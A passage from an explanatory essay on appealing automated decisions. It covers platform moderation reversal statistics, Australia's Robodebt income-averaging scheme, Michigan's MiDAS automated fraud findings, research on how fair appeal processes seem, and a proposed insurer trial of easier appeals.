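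Platforms also publish accuracy figures that make their software look better than it is. Facebook reported accuracy of 100 percent, although by its own figures the software found only 52 percent of the content that broke the rules. Both figures can be correct after rounding, because nearly all posts are harmless and leaving a harmless post up counts as a correct decision.

The reversal figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. The number of automated decisions is also uncertain. In the EU database, Facebook and Instagram classified none of their decisions as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. X marked almost all of its decisions as made without automation, yet it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

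TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. If the same share applies to the 258.7 million actions, people were involved in about 23 million of them, over three times the number of reversals. In principle, every reversal could have corrected a decision that involved a person. The automated share has since stayed high, at 94.1 percent of removals in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

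Overall reversal rates also mix different kinds of complaint. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how platforms respond to reports of illegal content. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, reports that 24 percent of HateAid's internal complaints about negative decisions succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2 percent in 2025. A person who wants an abusive post removed may therefore be much less likely to succeed than the overall rate of 39 percent suggests.

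Very few disputes go any further. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025. Those bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of them. However, some of these bodies find for the user by default. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the Dublin-based Appeals Centre rules for the user when a platform does not send it the disputed content. Counting these default rulings, more than three-quarters of the Centre's decisions went against the platforms. For cases where the Centre did see the content, its *Transparency Report* (2025) gives overturn rates of about two-thirds for restricted goods and services and more than half for adult nudity and sexual activity. A default ruling is not evidence that the platform misjudged the post, though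 it may be a fair penalty for failing to cooperate.

### Robodebt and the averaged income

An appeal can correct one decision without changing the rule that produced it. This happened in Australia under Robodebt, a scheme the government used to reclaim welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, published its report in 2023.

The scheme compared the income in a person's tax record with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two did not match, the welfare agency asked for an explanation. If it received no answer, or no adequate payslips, it spread the taxed income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record, often the whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

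Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation treats them as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. Averaging causes this error even when the tax record is accurate, because Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, which an average does not show.

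The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt. They had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Many paid because they could not find these records or because they assumed the government was right.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected debts based on averages alone. The government did not appeal these rulings to a higher forum, where a decision would have carried more weight. The rulings were unpublished and did not bind the agency in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging other people's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not determine whether the scheme was lawful, and the royal commission found that officials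 had misled that investigation.

The practice ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis and stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020, it promised refunds. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

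Reading the reasons for successful appeals might have stopped Robodebt, since several tribunal members had identified the same fault in the rule. Counting those appeals would not have stopped it. This supports Abiri's proposal that organisations publish appeal results together with any resulting rule change. An agency could also be required to suspend a rule once reviewers have rejected it for the same reason a set number of times.

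### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. A discrepancy could easily have an innocent cause, such as a misunderstanding over the date or reason a job ended.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had stopped. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

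As in Australia, the accused had to disprove the claim. They could appeal, but only within a deadline, and some learned of the finding only when the state seized their money. As with the refused loan, contesting a decision starts with being notified of it, and the process failed at that step. A low number of appeals would not have shown that the findings were accurate, because people cannot appeal a decision they have not heard of.

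The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It later reviewed the cases and published results in 2017.

| How the agency made the finding of fraud | Cases | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

This review checked decisions about people who had never appealed, whom an appeal record leaves out. It also separates automated decisions from partly human ones, unlike the data from insurers and platforms. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but this does not prove that they corrected the software, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Staff were clearly not an adequate safeguard, because the agency still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people in cases where staff had taken part. Green's warning about nominal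 human oversight applies well to this agency.

Compensation took much longer. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court confirmed that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Robodebt and MiDAS both applied fixed rules that a person could have written on a page. Neither depended on modern machine learning, so replacing an opaque model with a simple one would not have prevented the harm. The agencies needed to test the rules on cases with known answers, and to prove a debt or fraud before demanding money.

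### Feeling fairly treated and getting errors corrected

People may judge a decision process partly by whether they can challenge it. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between hypothetical ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, which differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest.

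One of their reasons was that such a review seemed most likely to produce a favourable outcome, so a review could seem fairer because people expect to win. Others wanted the reviewer to understand their situation fully, or valued the dignity of being heard. An organisation could give people a hearing without correcting any mistakes.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about a loan application with high or low stakes. They varied explanations, human oversight and the possibility of contesting the decision. Explanations improved participants' view of the information they received, and being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

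The last result seems to conflict with the preference for human reviewers in the study by Lyons and colleagues, but the two studies asked about different things. A person who supervises a system in the background may matter less to an applicant than one who will listen to an objection. Letting people contest decisions might even be an easier way to win approval than oversight. That is a reason for caution, because participants never learned whether the imaginary appeals corrected anything.

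In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in an online experiment. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or gave participants a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to automation, inconsistent rules and moderation itself. A reviewer who can change only the particular decision cannot address most of those complaints.

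More recent surveys ask people about systems they have dealt with. In a July 2025 poll cited by KFF, 24 percent of insured US adults said their insurer had delayed a treatment, service or medicine in the past two years, and nearly seven in ten called prior authorisation a burden. Insurers' records for 2025 show a median response time of about a day for standard requests. The poll and the records can both be accurate, because half of all requests take longer than the median and the published figures do not show how much longer. An organisation that relied on its median response time would miss many of the people with the most reason to complain.

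The three experiments measured attitudes to decisions, not errors corrected in real cases, so they cannot show whether an appeal channel makes decisions more accurate. Appeal records show how many decisions were reversed, but not how people felt or what would have happened under a different procedure.

An insurer could run one trial to test whether making appeals easier leaves fewer wrong refusals uncorrected, and whether patients value the appeal process itself or mainly the treatment they obtain through it. It could send every refused patient the legally required notice, and also send a randomly chosen half a partly completed appeal form and the name of someone who can help. Independent doctors would then review a random sample of refusals from both halves, whether or not the patients had appealed, to compare how many wrong refusals remained. To address the second question, the insurer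 could survey both groups and separate the results for patients who won, lost or never appealed.
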